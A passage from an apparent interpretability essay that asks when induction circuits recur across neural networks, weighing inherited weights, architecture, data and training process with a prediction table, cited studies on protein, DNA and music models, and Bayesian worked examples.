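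Such groups can be misleading if the networks in one are just learning more slowly. Saphra's team faced this problem when copies of a text classifier, fine-tuned with different seeds, fell into distinct clusters. The team checked earlier stages of training and found that networks near the center of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, while some others moved to the better cluster. Most of the evidence suggests that, given the same architecture and data, the training recipe largely determines when a circuit forms and what forms before it. The layer where the circuit forms varies by chance, as does the choice between solutions that do the training task about equally well.

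## What each warrant predicts for an unseen model

If one transformer has an induction circuit, the four warrants (inherited weights, shared architecture, the data and task, and the training process) sometimes lead to different predictions about whether another model has it too. The table treats each warrant as the only reason circuits recur, which is an exaggeration but makes the predictions easy to check. "Behavior" means continuing a repeated sequence by any method, and "algorithm" means storing each token together with its predecessor and looking it up later.

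| Unseen model | Inherited weights | Architecture | Data and task | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuned descendant | Yes, in the same heads | Yes, the algorithm | Yes, the behavior, if the new data repeat | Yes, with little change after short training |
| The same recipe with a new seed | No prediction | Yes, the algorithm | Yes, the behavior | Yes, the algorithm, at about the same time but perhaps in other layers |
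| A transformer trained on non-language data | No prediction | Yes, the algorithm | Yes, the behavior, if the data repeat reliably | No firm prediction |
| A different architecture trained on the same text | No prediction | Unlikely | Yes, the behavior, perhaps the algorithm | No firm prediction |
| A transformer whose task has no repeated patterns | No prediction | Yes, the algorithm | No | No, since copying would not reduce the error |
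| **What would count against the warrant** | A descendant that copies with different heads from its ancestor's | A transformer with enough layers but no induction circuit | Poor copying in a model trained on reliably repetitive data, or good copying in one trained without repetition | Seeds that reach different algorithms, or form the circuit at very different times |

"No prediction" means only that descent gives no reason to expect the circuit; the model's architecture or task might still give one.

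Most of the models researchers have examined belong in the upper rows, where the warrants largely agree. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), for example, reports induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978 for eight small open language models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. All eight are transformers trained on ordinary text, so architecture, task and training process all predict this result, and it is not evidence for one over the others. Pythia-160M scored highest, which is further evidence that *Architecture, Not Scale* missed that model's induction heads.

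The eight models were less alike in how much these heads mattered. In one model from Meta's OPT family and two from Pythia, disabling the strongest head impaired copying clearly more than disabling a random head, but the effect was weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 family. Backup heads could explain the difference, since Singh and colleagues' small network copied almost as well without its strongest head.

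### Fine-tuned descendants and new seeds

The fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B that kept using their ancestor's 72 heads are good evidence for the top left entry. Google's Gemma3-12B is weaker evidence. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) compares its retrieval heads, which find a relevant item in a long input, with those of a tuned version. Some of the top 5% of heads are the same in both versions, and others are new. But a head that rose just past the fixed cutoff counts as new even if its function never changed.

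For new seeds, the training process allows a more precise prediction. Aoyama and colleagues found a rule for when induction heads begin to form. If each update uses $B$ passages of $C$ tokens, the heads begin to form after about

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, that is about 46 million tokens. With 128 such passages, it is about 170 million, although the model reaches that total in fewer updates.

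The predicted and observed onsets correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, and the onset varied little across three seeds in the six settings that the team repeated. A new seed that formed the heads ten times later than the rule predicts would count against the rule. However, the team fitted the rule to natural text and expects a different vocabulary size to shift the onset.

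### Transformers for proteins, DNA and music

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and many contain the same segment twice, sometimes with a few amino acids replaced. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) examined two transformers, ESM-3 and ESM-C, trained to fill in hidden amino acids. When the researchers hid one amino acid in a repeated segment, both models recovered it at least 99% of the time if the two copies were identical and about 79% if they differed.

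In the early layers, some heads attend to positions at fixed distances before and after the gap and gather information about its neighbors. In the middle layers, induction heads attend to the matching position in the other copy and retrieve the amino acid there. In ESM-3, 149 of the 1,152 heads consistently appeared in the circuit. Of these, 99 attended to positions at fixed distances, 43 favored particular amino acids, and seven were induction heads.

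The algorithm therefore resembles the one in language models, but some of the components that feed it are specific to proteins. Some neurons respond to groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution, which probably helps the models match imperfect copies. Of the two protein models, ESM-3 uses neurons sensitive to how the protein folds and ESM-C does not, perhaps because only ESM-3 was trained on protein structures.

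This result shows that induction heads do not require human language. It does not separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the task, because the models are transformers and proteins contain many repeats.

The evidence for DNA is about behavior, not circuits. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and Revsine, 2025) found that Evo2, a model trained mainly to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, infers patterns better when given more examples. Evo2 combines attention with other kinds of layers, so even a finding about its circuits would not cleanly test the predictions in the transformer row.

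In *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) extended the test to several kinds of data. They wrote 100 rules for transforming strings of eight bits, such as reversing the bits, and encoded the same rules as digits, DNA letters, amino acids, pixels or waves. Each model received examples of a rule and then had to apply it to a new string. As a control, the researchers shuffled the outputs so the examples no longer illustrated the rule.

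Correct examples improved accuracy over the control by 9.9 percentage points in a protein model and 31.4 points in a model trained on integer sequences, with gains for language, DNA, images and time series in between. But a chess model showed no gain, and a model trained on piano performances gained only about one point. These tasks require more than copying, so we can't infer from success or failure whether a model has induction heads.

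The failures may also reflect a poor test. The researchers had to encode bits as knight moves for the chess model, and another encoding might have worked. They suggest treating the matter in a Bayesian way, starting with a probability that the ability exists and lowering it after each failed attempt. With invented numbers, suppose that the starting probability is 0.8 and that the test detects the ability 60% of the time when it is present. One failure lowers the probability to

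$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 1} \approx 0.62$$

Someone who fails to find an induction circuit in an unfamiliar model should reason in the same way.

In *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?*, Fathi (2026) better tests the effect of the data by training small two-layer transformers on different kinds of music. On a collection of folk tunes, a model with access to the previous 336 tokens had 71% less prediction error than one with access to only six. On recorded piano performances, where exact repeats are much rarer, the reduction was 9%.

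Most of the gain on folk tunes came from copying. Overwriting the earlier occurrence of a passage removed the gain, but corrupting an equally large unrelated passage did not. The folk scores also contain repeat signs, which the software expanded into note-for-note copies, so the amount of repetition depends partly on how people prepared the data.

The amount of copying varied with the data although the basic architecture stayed the same, as the task warrant predicts. With a context of 96 tokens, copying emerged abruptly and depended on the seed, so one trained model is a poor guide to others in that setting. Fathi did not examine the attention heads and calls the link to induction heads an analogy.

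### Other architectures and other ways to copy

Mamba supports the task warrant in the fourth row, because it has no attention heads but matches transformers at the level of the algorithm.

Even within transformers, the number of induction heads is a poor measure of how well a model copies. The modified models in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, which have a component dedicated to copying, usually concentrated induction in a single head, but they continued random sequences almost perfectly at every length tested. Ordinary models got worse as the distance between the repeats grew, and on sequences of 2,048 tokens one of them did worse than uniform guessing. A researcher who expected a dozen heads because the task demands copying would have been wrong to take so few as a sign of poor copying.

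### When copying earns nothing

A transformer whose task has no repeated patterns should still form induction heads if their recurrence depends on architecture, but not if it depends on the task. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments with artificial text, induction heads failed to form when repeats were too rare or unreliable, which favors the task explanation. A critic could object, though, that artificial text differs from real language in other ways.

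Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, avoided much of this problem by keeping the text and changing what the model learned from it. They trained two 1-billion-parameter transformers on the same collection of text. For one, they ignored the error on any token the model could have predicted by copying, meaning that the same pair of tokens had occurred earlier in the passage. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the training signal.

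At the end of training, the altered model's accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of the altered model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the score of the token they should have copied.

The researchers also ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that the altered model had just learned from fewer tokens. They trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 updates it had 93.5% accuracy, about the same as the ordinary model's 93.7%, while the altered model had 13.3%.

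This is strong evidence against the idea that the transformer layout is enough by itself, though a faint tendency remained. Previous-token heads may form for other reasons, such as joining the pieces of a word, and later heads can use their output. Inserting the output of an early layer from a partly trained model into a network with random weights raised the highest prefix-matching score in the network's later layers from 0.076 to 0.122. The altered model could also still benefit from copying near-identical tokens, such as "National" with and without a space before it. A stricter version that also ignored these tokens reduced accuracy by 89%.

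Repetition in the data does not guarantee an induction head either. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied sequences in which a trigger token appears twice and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. In the training sequences, the same number of irrelevant tokens, $\ell$, always came before the first trigger and between the first answer and the second trigger. If $\ell$ is 3, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A model can therefore copy the token at the midpoint of the sequence, without matching any tokens.

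Which method the model learned depended on how much $\ell$ varied between sequences. If $q_\ell$ is the share of sequences with a given $\ell$, the relevant quantity is

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

$R$ is 1 when $\ell$ is always 10, and 0.14 when $\ell$ is equally likely to be any integer from 10 to 19. Kawata and colleagues proved, for a simplified one-layer transformer, that a low $R$ leads to an induction head and a high $R$ to the positional shortcut. The threshold between the two outcomes falls as the number of possible trigger tokens rises.

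Both methods give the right answer on every training sequence, so their answers differ only on sequences where the two gaps are unequal. Anyone testing an unseen model for induction should therefore vary the length and layout of the sequences.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that hypothesis A attributes the recurrence of induction circuits to the transformer architecture, that hypothesis T attributes it to the task of predicting repetitive text, and that each starts with a probability of 0.5. Both predict the circuit in every transformer trained on ordinary text. A researcher who examines thirty such transformers and finds it in all of them multiplies the odds by

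$$\left(\frac{1}{1}\right)^{30} = 1$$

so the two hypotheses remain equally likely.

Now the researcher examines a state-space model trained on ordinary text. Suppose that the probability of finding the circuit there is 0.1 under A and 0.9 under T. If the circuit is there, the probability of T becomes

$$P(T \mid \text{circuit}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

The result from the state-space model also changes the forecast for another new architecture, which results from thirty transformers could not do. Before the experiment, the probability of finding the circuit there was $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.5$. Afterwards, it is $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$. If the state-space model had lacked the circuit, the forecast would have fallen to 0.18.

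The size of the change depends on how specifically the circuit is defined. If having "the circuit" means only that the model copies repeated text in some way, a believer in A might not be surprised to find it in a state-space model. If the finding has a probability of 0.6 under A instead of 0.1, it raises the probability of T only to 0.6.

A third possibility is that the circuit needs both attention layers and repetitive data. Suppose that all three hypotheses start out equally probable, and that the researcher first trains a transformer without rewarding it for copying and finds no circuit. If that outcome has a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.9 under each of the others, A falls to 0.05, while T and the combined hypothesis are tied at 0.47. The state-space model can break this tie, since the circuit is as unlikely there under the combined hypothesis as under A.

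### Why relatives count for little

The forecast treats each model as separate evidence, but fine-tuned copies of one model provide nearly the same evidence. Felsenstein made this point about related species, and the formula for their effective number also applies to models. Twenty copies whose induction scores have a correlation of 0.9 count as only about 1.1 independent models, while three models with a correlation of 0.1 count as 2.5.

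Researchers need models that differ in the suspected cause and have no recent common ancestor. Thirty unrelated transformers could be independent and still support A and T equally. Twenty models fine-tuned from one Mamba model could help separate the two hypotheses, but would count as little more than one test.

### Which models to examine first

Powell and Mariscal note that the most direct test of Gould's thesis would be to observe many histories of life that began under a wide range of conditions. Biologists have only one history to observe, but researchers who study neural networks can rerun training, change one condition and, as Simon and colleagues emphasize, record every weight throughout.

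The best starting point for separating the effects of architecture from those of the task is a network without attention, trained from scratch on the same text as a transformer that researchers have already studied. A state-space model distilled from a transformer would be a poor choice, as would an architecture whose designers kept it because it did well on recall tests. The test must also be able to detect an unfamiliar mechanism, since Arora and colleagues at first missed induction in Mamba by looking in the wrong places.

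Şahin and colleagues have trained transformers on real text with no reward for copying, but mainly with one architecture and one collection of text. Repeating the experiment with a state-space model would show whether the reward matters in the same way there.

Fine-tuning a model on ordinary text cannot separate inheritance from task, because both predict that the circuit will survive. Researchers could instead fine-tune one copy on data with no repeats and another on repetitive data, then track the original heads in each. Survival in both copies would favor inheritance. If the heads faded only in the copy without repeats, the circuit would depend on training data that keeps it useful.

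To test the effect of the training process, researchers could change only the optimizer or the penalty on large weights. They would need to run each condition with several random seeds, especially when the data contain barely enough repetition for the circuit to form.

Researchers cannot always choose which models they study. Trott points out that companies and laboratories build models for their own purposes, so the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, and most come without alternative seeds or training snapshots. Pythia and OLMo 2 are exceptions. Trott recommends that more developers release open models trained under controlled conditions.

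### Would automated tools make prediction unnecessary?

If software could find the circuits in any model quickly, researchers could examine each new model directly and would have less reason to extrapolate. Trott replies to this objection that a theory of what makes two models alike would itself be a sign of scientific progress, whatever its practical use. Trott adds that automated tools would produce an enormous amount of data about individual models, and researchers would need a vocabulary to describe how those models are alike and how they differ.

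These replies explain why scientists would still want a theory, but they are little help to someone who only wants to know whether a particular model contains a particular circuit. If the tools were reliable and the weights available, that person would do better to examine the model directly.

Prediction would remain useful when researchers cannot inspect a model, either because its developer keeps the weights private or because it does not exist yet. A developer choosing between two architectures or two sets of training data has to decide before there is a circuit to find. Automated search also requires some account of what to search for, and two current methods differ substantially in which components they assign to the same circuit. A well-supported prediction could help researchers decide which unexpected results to check again. Automated tools could in turn supply many more cases for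 testing the warrants.

Trott hopes that the field will build a typology, or "phylogeny", of models that predicts which pairs will share mechanisms, and along which axes. For fine-tuned models, family trees recovered from the weights already provide part of this typology. But such a tree would place two transformers trained from different random weights in separate families, even if their circuits were similar. A useful classification would therefore also have to record architecture, data, task and training recipe, and one model could have different closest relatives for different purposes. A Mamba model's closest relative might be a transformer trained on the same text for predicting whether it copies, but another Mamba model for predicting where it stores the link.
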